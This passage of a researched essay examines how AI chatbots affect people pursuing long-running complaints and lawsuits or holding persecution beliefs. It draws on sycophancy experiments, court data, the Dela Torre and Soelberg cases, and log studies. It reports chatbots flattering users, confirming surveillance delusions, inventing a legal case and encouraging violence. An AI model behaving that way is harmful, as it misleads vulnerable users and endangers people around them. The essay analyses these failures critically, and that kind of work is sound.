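The average effect was also modest. A person who began 80% sure of a conspiracy and changed by the average amount would still have been about 64% sure. For a complainant, a shift of that size might matter most before an expensive step, such as paying the fee for another appeal.

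### Feeling heard by an AI

People can feel heard by a machine, at least during a conversation. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written messages did. The feeling weakened when people learned that an AI had written the message.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a longer experiment, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew. By the end, they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined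 to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

The sycophantic assistant did not make users humbler about their own opinions, as feeling understood by another person tends to do. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their contacts with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough.

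These effects are small, and they were no stronger in people with weaker social ties. But they may matter more for someone with only one or two friends still willing to discuss the complaint. If explaining it to a sister starts to seem like hard work compared with typing it to an assistant, the person may stop trying, even though the sister is more likely than the assistant to say that the latest letter is a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. A complainant who has had years of refusals might find it even harder to choose an assistant that challenges them.

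Participants in these experiments used an assistant for at most three weeks. The studies of conflicts, warning labels and decisions each involved a single session, as did the conspiracy dialogues. Those dialogues show that a correction can last for two months, but they didn't test the effect of two months of daily conversation. The replayed chats came from long histories, but Moore and colleagues tested only the next reply, not its effect on anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. They also cleared the chat history after every conversation, whereas an assistant used throughout a dispute may have stored the user's whole side of the story.

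## Records from courts and complaint bodies since chatbots came into use

Unlike these experiments, court and complaint records cover disputes that went on for years with real money at stake. But they seldom include the conversations people had with an assistant before filing a motion or complaint.

### Eighty-four surges in demand

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which people's use of AI to deal with a public service may have strained it. The paper defines "flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains the service. Its definition of AI agents includes ordinary chatbots.

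The researchers searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries. They used a language model to suggest 2,288 services that might be affected, search the web for evidence and draft a record for each. One of the researchers then checked the results. A case had to meet three conditions to be included. AI had to make the service easier to use in a specific way, for example by drafting a complaint that people could submit online. Officials or another good source had to show that requests had changed in a way consistent with that use of AI. An official or a reputable outside source also had to have attributed the change to AI. About 4% of the services met all three conditions.

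Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87% of cases, AI made it easy to produce legally sophisticated text, and people handled the rest of the process themselves. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, and complaints to regulators accounted for ten. A few cases involved organised campaigns or fraud, but most involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

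The records closest to the case of the woman whose benefit stopped come from the German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits. Some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

The dataset can't show that AI caused any of this. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Policy changes and economic trouble also send people to courts and benefit offices. The researchers kept only cases in which somebody had blamed AI, so the dataset also can't show how common such surges are.

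Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. I doubt the officials were independent, since they read the same news about AI, and blaming a chatbot for a backlog is more comfortable than blaming a staff shortage. Officials also notice AI mainly when a submission looks AI-written, which would help explain why so many of the cases involve long legal text.

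None of this shows whether more people now complain for years. A surge could come from thousands of people writing once or a few writing constantly, and the dataset doesn't separate them. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the effort of filing has so far kept vexatious litigants rare, and that AI could make them more common. Ombudsmen could test this by counting repeat complainants before and after 2022, but none seems to have published such a count, or even a count of complaints written with AI.

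### Self-represented lawsuits in American federal courts

Better figures are available for American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and nearly all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them.

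By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were, over their first six months, adding 158% more entries to each court's dockets (the numbered lists of everything filed in a case) than before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from more people suing, and the rest from more documents per case.

Shah and Levy then ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and it wrongly flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before the AI period. They say they can't prove AI caused the increase in cases, because everyone got access to it at once, leaving no comparison group.

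Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the original paper ignored other causes, such as the Justice Department's retreat from civil rights enforcement, which leaves people to sue for themselves. It also objects to the paper's use of a commercial detector whose workings are secret. The department's retreat may explain some of the later rise, but the share of people suing for themselves was already climbing in fiscal 2024, before the department's Civil Rights Division lost most of its lawyers. The second objection is weaker, since a secret detector can still pass a test on old documents.

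The increase was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and similar disputes, where filing mostly involves describing what happened. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases. This fall is the opposite of what the German social courts report, and it is a reason not to assume that every benefits office is receiving large numbers of AI-written appeals.

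Cohen-Sasson also looked at how AI-written complaints fare. The study scored complaints on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words AI uses often, and a varied vocabulary. It then compared high-scoring complaints filed since ChatGPT's release with the rest from the same period, leaving out complaints on standard court forms.

| | Looks AI-written | Does not |
|---|---|---|
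| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Court waived the filing fee | 27% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 61% | 54% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

The complaints that look AI-written cite more law and are more often dismissed. AI may be making weak claims look professional, or encouraging people to file claims they would once have dropped. One group had only three wins, so the last row can't show whether AI helps or hurts the chance of winning.

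Part of the gap in dismissals may be an artefact of which cases were counted. The last three rows include only cases that had already ended, and those cases had not all had the same time to finish. AI use rose throughout the period, so the AI-written complaints were filed later on average, and a recent case that has already ended is likely to be one that a judge dismissed quickly. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by giving every case the same follow-up time, and they saw little change in the quality of self-represented cases.

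### The Dela Torre case

Graciela Dela Torre's dispute with a disability insurer shows in more detail than these aggregate figures what can happen when one person takes a closed claim to an assistant. Most of the public account comes from the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, on 4 March 2026. The account below follows the insurer's complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), and no court has tested most of it.

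Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer, Nippon Express USA. In 2019 she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, saying she could not handle small objects with her fingers. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued in December 2022, represented by lawyers, and settled on 2 January 2024, giving up every claim connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

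On 3 January 2025 she wrote to her lawyer that errors and missing documents had affected the settlement, and that she wanted to challenge it. Four days later he rejected her account of the errors, reminded her that she had signed a release, and told her that the case could not be reopened.

She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her judgement). According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT replied that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility, and that this was gaslighting. She then fired her lawyers.

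If that is an accurate summary, ChatGPT commented on the lawyer's manner but did not address the question that mattered, whether the release prevented her from suing again. A brusque letter can still be right about the law. An assistant could have agreed that the letter was hard to read after such a long dispute, explained what a release does, and suggested showing the agreement to a different lawyer. The reply she reportedly got resembles the flattery in the sycophancy experiments, but here it may have led her to lose the one adviser who was telling her no.

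On 22 January she filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, under a federal rule that lets a court reopen a finished case for reasons such as misconduct or new evidence. She argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she received the agreement late and found terms she had not known about. She filed two days before the rule's one-year deadline for these arguments. A blank signature page would be a serious matter, and it was not absurd to ask a judge to consider it. The judge denied the motion on 13 February, held that the agreement was valid, and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

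While waiting for that ruling, she had sent the insurer a subpoena demanding its surveillance records within five days and asked to add one of its senior executives to the case so she could question him. Insurers sometimes film disability claimants, so she may have had grounds for suspicion. But her case had been closed for a year, and a subpoena was the wrong way to find out whether the insurer had filmed her.

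On 12 February, a day before she lost the motion, she sued two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup. In March she added Nippon Life to that lawsuit. Over the following year she filed dozens of motions and requests for "judicial notice", in which a party asks the court to accept a fact without proof. One request cited a case called *Carr v. Gateway*. Nippon Life found no such case at the reference she gave. When it asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same reference and a confident summary.

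In July 2025 the court gave the insurer's lawyer more time because he had been hurt in an accident. Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove his injuries, and later that month she accused him of forgery. By then her accusations had spread from the insurer to her own lawyers and the opposing lawyer, much as the accusations made by the man with the mortgage did.

Nippon Life says she acted out of anger and revenge, but it is not a neutral witness, because it is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI, and she accused one of its lawyers of forgery. Its complaint summarises the exchange about gaslighting without quoting it. ChatGPT's authorship of the filings is fairly well supported, since they share its layout and small icons, and she told the court that it was a tool for people like her. There is little evidence that ChatGPT started the dispute,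 because by Nippon Life's own account she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement before she asked ChatGPT about it.

### How many documents she filed

Reports of the case give different totals for the court filings. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) mentions 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena, all from the first lawsuit. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives more than 60 filings and a subpoena across both lawsuits. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* refers to "dozens of motions".

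Nippon Life's own lists give a higher total. The first lawsuit has the 30 documents Pierga mentions, plus the motion to reopen. For the second, Nippon Life lists 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, but one document is on both lists, which leaves 57. That makes 88, excluding the new complaint and its later versions. Either 60 or 88 could be an honest count, depending on what is included, so anyone citing a total should say which lawsuit and which kinds of document it covers.

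### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. It said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were proper. It also said users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

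OpenAI further argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Kalish thinks the company is inconsistent in presenting ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice while describing it as a program that merely predicts words. I don't think it is, since a word predictor can be useful. But calling ChatGPT a word predictor does little to answer Nippon Life's reply that a company is responsible for the tool it makes, whatever the tool knows.

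Illinois lets people act for themselves in court but does not let an unlicensed friend do the legal work for them. Kalish says the case would be easy if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help, but it is harder to decide whether ChatGPT is more like the friend or a book of legal forms. Nippon Life relied on a nineteenth-century law about unlicensed persons. It left out a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services, though Kalish considers that law the more obvious fit.

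The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. Nippon Life has asked the court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. If the court grants that order, OpenAI might have to stop helping anyone in the state draft legal papers, including people whose insurers were wrong. If OpenAI wins, the person who files the papers will probably remain the only one held responsible for them. Neither result would settle whether ChatGPT gave Dela Torre good advice.

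### How courts treat AI-written papers

Judges have mostly dealt with invented cases and have said less about the volume of filings. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to punish a self-represented man whom it suspected of citing cases that AI had made up. It reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter" and that they share responsibility for what they file.

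Pierga reports that courts ordered other litigants to pay penalties of $10,000 in Missouri, where the court also considered the appeal frivolous, and $2,900 in Michigan. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes a worker in Oklahoma who asked the court to punish his employer's lawyers for making false claims. The lawyers pointed out that his own motion cited fictitious cases and asked for $7,000. The judge fined him $500.

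Someone who has spent their savings on a dispute may not be able to afford even the smaller fine, and the damage to their credibility could be worse. A judge who finds one invented case has reason to doubt the rest of the document, including the parts that are true. Most complaints to an ombudsman don't need case law. An assistant should leave out any case or statute it has not looked up in a reliable source, and ask the user to open the source too.

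Alaska's courts train clerks, librarians and help-centre staff to acknowledge that people use AI, without talking down to them, and to direct them to reliable court resources. Unlike a fine, this gives people a human to ask. Pierga gives no results for the scheme, which takes staff time that many courts don't have.

### Why a long legal letter says less about its writer

Complaint staff could once take a long letter full of legal language as a sign of an unusually persistent complainant. In the 2004 Australian study, misused legal terms were far more common among such complainants than among others. Writing such a letter took days, and few people with a minor grievance would bother, but with a chatbot anyone can now produce one in a minute.

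*AI in complaints*, the Western Australian ombudsman's page of advice for public agencies, lists signs that a complaint came from AI. Several of them closely resemble the old warning signs.

| Warning sign in 2004 | Sign of AI writing now |
|---|---|
| Misused legal terms | Laws or policies that don't clearly relate to the complaint |
| Long and hard to follow | Long or complex sentences and repeated phrases |
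| Capitals, underlining and other emphasis | Very formal language in a rigid layout |
| Passages that make no sense | Factual errors, or a placeholder nobody filled in |

Only the third row differs much. An official who still relied on the other signs would mistake many ordinary ChatGPT users for people consumed by a grievance.

In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 complainants, 50 of them unusually persistent, flagging misused legal terms picked out 21 of the 50 and 199 other people. Suppose that 18% of all complainants now use AI, the share Shah and Levy found in recent federal complaints, and, as a guess, that half of the AI users' drafts cite law that doesn't apply. By a rough calculation, the office would then flag about 24 persistent complainants and nearly 1,080 others, so the share of correct flags would fall from almost 10% to about 2%.

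Cohen-Sasson's results support the same conclusion. Complaints that look AI-written contain more legal citations, but they come more often from first-time litigants. Heavy citation would suggest an experienced litigant under the older interpretation.

An assistant can remove the capitals, insults and threats from a complaint before anyone at the office sees them. This usually helps everybody, but it could also hide that the writer is desperate. If a user types that they can't go on and then asks for a polite letter to the insurer, they may have told nobody else, and the assistant should respond to that before it writes the letter.

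How often a person writes is probably still a better sign of their state of mind than how long each letter is, because until recently the person had to decide to send every one. The number of Dela Torre's documents, 88, is better evidence of her state of mind than the legal style of any of them. Frequency may become a weaker sign as AI agents become able to file papers and chase replies without being asked each time, and it was never evidence of whether the complaint was sound.

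### People who could not have written it themselves

Many people with sound claims have never managed to put them in writing. Ombudsman WA tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make it clearer. It also says that whether AI was used doesn't matter if staff can understand the problem. Pierga quotes Jonah Perlin, a law professor and former court clerk, as saying that people without lawyers often could not make an argument in the form the court required. Perlin thinks AI can help with that, although it can also make something false look convincing.

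In the Dela Torre case, Nippon Life says that someone with no legal training and with ailments in her hands and elbows could never have filed so much without ChatGPT. That is probably true, but it would be equally true of a person with damaged hands whose insurer had cheated them, so the claim unintentionally supports the argument that chatbots help people with valid complaints. It also seems inconsistent with Nippon Life's decision to stop her benefits because she was no longer disabled, though its policy may have defined disability narrowly.

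AI help with complaints may still be useful even though few AI-written complaints succeed. Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people file and the same proportion win, more people win in total. Some people also value having a court receive their complaint, even if they lose. But research on the frustration effect suggests that another quick dismissal may be harder to bear for someone who has already had years of refusals than for a first-time plaintiff.

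Offices' responses to the extra volume could hurt these people most. In 14 of the 84 cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, governments had made the service harder to use. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such measures work quickly, but they deter poorer and less confident people more than determined ones. The researchers prefer that governments redesign forms and check identities online, which takes longer. In the meantime, an assistant that keeps letters short saves time for both its user and the next person in the queue.

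### Short accounts in the person's own words

The NSW Ombudsman assesses complaints the same way whether or not the person used AI, and welcomes accounts in people's own words based on their own experience. It warns that AI tools don't understand the facts of an individual case, and that mistakes in a complaint can cause delays because staff have to clear them up. Ireland's ombudsman also asks for the person's own words.

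Ombudsman WA's public page *Using AI to Write Complaints* tells people to phone if they need help with the wording. For those who prefer AI, it suggests a prompt that names the agency and asks for a complaint that is "simple, clear and explains in my own voice" what happened. The person then fills in what they want the agency to do.

The prompt works well for a first complaint because it leads to a short account and makes the person name an outcome. For a complaint that has been running for years, it leaves out what earlier decisions found and what has changed since, which the office most needs to know. An assistant also can't write in someone's voice if all it has is a line of facts. It may work better for the person to type or dictate the story first, however untidily, and then ask the assistant to shorten it, put the dates in order and add nothing.

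The woman whose benefit stopped might end up with something like this:

> In March you stopped my benefit because your records showed that I had moved. I have not moved. Your review in June did not mention my tenancy agreement, so I enclose it again with this year's council tax bill. Please correct the record and pay what I have missed since March.

An official could read that in half a minute and know which document to look for. In a ten-page version citing human rights law, the same tenancy agreement might not appear until page seven.

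The advice on privacy is harder to follow, because an assistant needs the text of a refusal to explain it. Ombudsman WA tells people not to enter names, personal details or confidential information into public AI tools, and the NSW Ombudsman warns that its own letters may contain confidential material. A reasonable compromise is to remove names, addresses and reference numbers and paste only the paragraphs that give the reasons.

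Ombudsman WA also advises agencies on responding to people who use AI to challenge a decision. It says staff may point out that a reply seems to come from AI and may have misread the agency's letter, and ask the person to explain in their own words. A phone call would be a good way to do this, since it also gives the person someone to talk to. But staff could come to treat "this looks like AI" as another reason to stop reading, as they sometimes have with "vexatious". People who learned English from textbooks or spent a career in an office may write formal, tightly structured letters without using AI.

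## Conversation logs and cases of suspected surveillance

Unlike most court files, conversation logs show what the assistant wrote. They are hard to obtain because companies keep them private. People who hand over their own logs mostly do so because they feel harmed.

### One week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The data came from Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed Sharma and McCain. The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways they would regret. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do.

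To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.
3. The same model described what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

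One scale measured distortion of reality. A conversation counted as mild if Claude left a wrong statistic uncorrected, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. Opus graded 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

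These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. The rates are also averages across all uses of Claude, about 40% of which is software development. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The study doesn't give a rate for people pursuing old complaints, which could be far above the average.

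The grading is also less exact than two decimal places suggest. Opus came within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but one level on the four-level scale separates moderate from severe. Severe cases are so rare that if Opus wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about 750 of the roughly 1,100 severe cases. Some severe cases were probably missed too, since the first screening lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

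### Persecution stories and the ratings users gave them

One group of severe conversations concerned surveillance and persecution. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users described social media activity, technical glitches, incidents at work and coincidental timing. Claude treated these as proof that relatives, colleagues, government agencies or criminals were acting together, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as further proof, and added more people to the plot. Claude rarely questioned whether the story was plausible or suggested seeing a professional.

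Claude rarely invented things outright in the wider set of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion. Most often, it agreed with what the user already believed. The most common subject was someone else's state of mind. A complainant who asks why an official ignored a letter is asking about this, and the assistant cannot know the answer. Most of the conversations escalated, and users rarely tested their beliefs.

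Another group of conversations resembles long-running complaints more closely, although the researchers classified it as moral judgement. It includes legal disputes, workplace conflicts and criticism of institutions. Claude assigned blame in percentages, made confident guesses about opponents' motives, and praised the user's tactics with words like "devastating" and "kill shot". Users then relied on these verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive action against neighbours, institutions and relatives. Even a user who isn't deluded and has a sound case against an insurer may come away from such a conversation wanting to destroy a claims handler.

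The study can't show how many of the persecution stories were true. Opus had only the user's account from which to judge whether a belief was delusional. Some suspicions of surveillance are correct, as the women deceived by undercover police officers eventually proved. The summary also includes the phrase "This is stalking", which would be accurate for a woman whose former husband has put a tracker in her car. Stories involving several intelligence services are much less likely to be true. But Claude's certainty was unjustified in either case, because it hadn't checked anything.

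Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rated such exchanges, using a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they regretted, such as sending a message that didn't sound like them. People can regret a message once they see its effect, but someone who has come to believe in a plot has no reason to give the conversation a thumbs down.

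The ratings cover all kinds of distorted beliefs, including spiritual ones, so they don't show what people thought of the persecution stories specifically. They also come only from users who chose to give a rating, and each applies to a whole conversation. Still, their direction is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred an assistant that approved of them.

Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared. On this evidence, that kind of training neither causes nor corrects the problem.

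The study treats each conversation separately. If someone discussed the same insurer with Claude every night for a year, the researchers would see only unlinked conversations from a single week. They would also miss any later change of mind.

### Logs from nineteen people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed individuals for much longer in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a separate paper from the DelusionEval test, in which newer models continued old conversations. The researchers advertised a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred some participants. The final sample was 19 people with 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages were exchanged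 with GPT-4o.

The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how often chatbots harm people or what distinguishes a harmful conversation from one that went well.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "dismisses counterevidence" or "endorses delusion". A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions and agreed with 78% of them, but with only 61% of those where Gemini had applied a code. Two researchers also checked every message Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

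Most of the chatbots' messages contained flattery. The paper puts the share at over 70% in one place and over 80% in another, perhaps because one figure averages across users and the other pools all messages. A typical reply restated and extended what the user had said, then called it unique and claimed it had enormous implications. In one reply, the chatbot predicted that the user would be interviewed, "monitored (a little)", validated and eventually recruited, presenting surveillance as a sign of the user's importance.

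Three of the 19 came to feel that someone was watching them. One had been discussing science fiction and began to think they were a character with supernatural powers. Another had invented a ritual greeting to confirm the chatbot's identity and believed the chatbot was building them a special AI system. The third wanted to kill OpenAI employees because they believed the company was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

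In a fourth case, the user believed that the chatbot was sentient and suffering, but took other people's doubts seriously enough to show it articles and comments from people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had found something that others had worked hard to suppress. If a complainant pastes in a sister's objection for the assistant to rebut, her doubts could likewise stop being a check on the complainant's beliefs.

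The chatbots dealt with suicidal thoughts better than with violent ones, though not well:

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Another passage in the paper gives the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence as 17%. This is probably an error, because 17% is the rate at which they discouraged it, and the introduction also gives the rate of encouragement as a third. These percentages are based on a few dozen messages, many of which may have come from a single user.

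The summaries of the 19 cases mostly concern sentient AI, invented physics and spiritual powers, and none describes a dispute with an insurer, court or benefits office. The logs show how a chatbot can strengthen a belief that began in the conversation, but many complainants have held their belief for years before they first use a chatbot.

### What kept the beliefs going

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a study led by Ashish Mehta, uses logs from the same 19 people to estimate how much earlier delusional messages from the user and the chatbot each raised the odds that the next message from either would endorse a delusion. The strongest influence the researchers found was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, though people usually blame such delusions on sycophancy.

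| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Average effect on the odds that the next message endorses a delusion |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's own, on the chatbot | About 3 times higher |
| The user's own, on the user | About 1.5 times higher |
| The chatbot's, on the user | About 1.5 times higher |
| The user's, on the chatbot | About 1.3 times higher |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own statements influenced it for longer, so it tended to stay consistent with what it had already said. If an assistant has told a user that two officials are colluding, it may keep treating this as established even on days when the user is less sure.

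This suggests testing whether an assistant can take back something it should never have said, which most evaluations don't do. It is another reason to start a new conversation now and then, provided the assistant's stored notes don't carry over its old conclusions.

The analysis shows the order in which messages tended to appear, which doesn't prove that one caused another. A bad night might make someone write more wildly for an hour and also draw wilder replies. In the checks, human raters also rejected about a third of the user messages that the classifier had marked as delusional. The model counts only endorsements, so it can't show what happens after a chatbot disagrees.

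### Psychiatric records and company estimates

Psychiatric records can show what was happening in a person's life outside the chat. Moore and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Olsen and two co-authors searched psychiatrists' case notes from a large health service and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it and the psychiatrist thinks it worth writing down, so the search must have missed some cases. Some of the 38 patients may also have been getting worse anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, adds that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't say what they told it. It concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

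Individual case reports show more of the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Six weeks of medication had helped only a little, and his parents reported that he was increasingly secretive. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI system. The belief came first, so the AI can't have started it, though it may have helped sustain it.

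*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* likewise describes the chatbot as one of several factors affecting the patient's behaviour and treatment, not as the primary cause. It recommends that doctors ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what, and discuss limiting access while someone is acutely ill. If a patient has nobody else to talk to, limiting access would probably work only if someone started calling them.

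OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

OpenAI's figure is close to Anthropic's 0.076%, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users by their apparent state of mind, whatever ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations by what might happen to the user's beliefs, whether or not the user was ill. Neither figure measures how often chatbots harm people. Some people in any population that large are psychotic or manic in a given week, so OpenAI's figure would be above zero even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need to follow similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot and see who became ill first.

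### The Soelberg case

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. According to Fortune (2025), police said that he killed her and then himself in early August 2025. The following account of his conversations with ChatGPT comes from two lawsuits that blame it for the deaths. No court has yet decided whether the account is accurate or whether the conversations contributed to the deaths.

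A bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in a California state court in December 2025. According to the complaint, as summarised in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), Soelberg thought he was under constant surveillance and asked ChatGPT to "decode" everyday things such as receipts, delayed deliveries and phone masts. When a blinking printer in his mother's home office disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was a surveillance device and that his mother knew. He also said that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents, which ChatGPT allegedly treated as part of a coordinated attempt to kill him.

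The bank says that ChatGPT never offered him an innocent explanation, but only the complete logs could confirm that. The complaint draws on conversations posted on social media, and people post the exchanges that impress them. So the quoted replies could be accurate even if ChatGPT sometimes wrote something more sensible.

If the account of the printer is right, Soelberg had noticed a blinking light, and ChatGPT went beyond agreeing with him by suggesting that his mother was an accomplice. Printers blink when they are low on ink or have lost their connection, and the manual usually lists what each pattern means. An assistant could have said so without commenting on his other beliefs. By the time he was accusing his mother of poisoning him, explaining the light would not have been enough. He had named someone he lived with as an attacker, and her safety mattered more than whether he was right.

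Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court later that month. It alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that enemies were trying to assassinate him. It argues that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT, but also describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". Both could be true, since a man who was already paranoid might never have become violent without the encouragement, but there is no way to test this.

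OpenAI called the case heartbreaking when the bank sued, and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress and guides people towards real-world support. In March 2026 it asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the estate's case because it overlapped with the state litigation. The judge refused on 13 April. According to Daily Journal (2026), the state case centres on the killing of Adams and the federal one on Soelberg's suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge doubted that deciding one would settle the other. The ruling lets the federal case continue but doesn't address its merits, and no trial of either suit appears to have begun by early December.

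Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 similar lawsuits pending against the company by September, 30 of them new suits over a single school massacre. The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

### When an assistant helps someone check a suspicion

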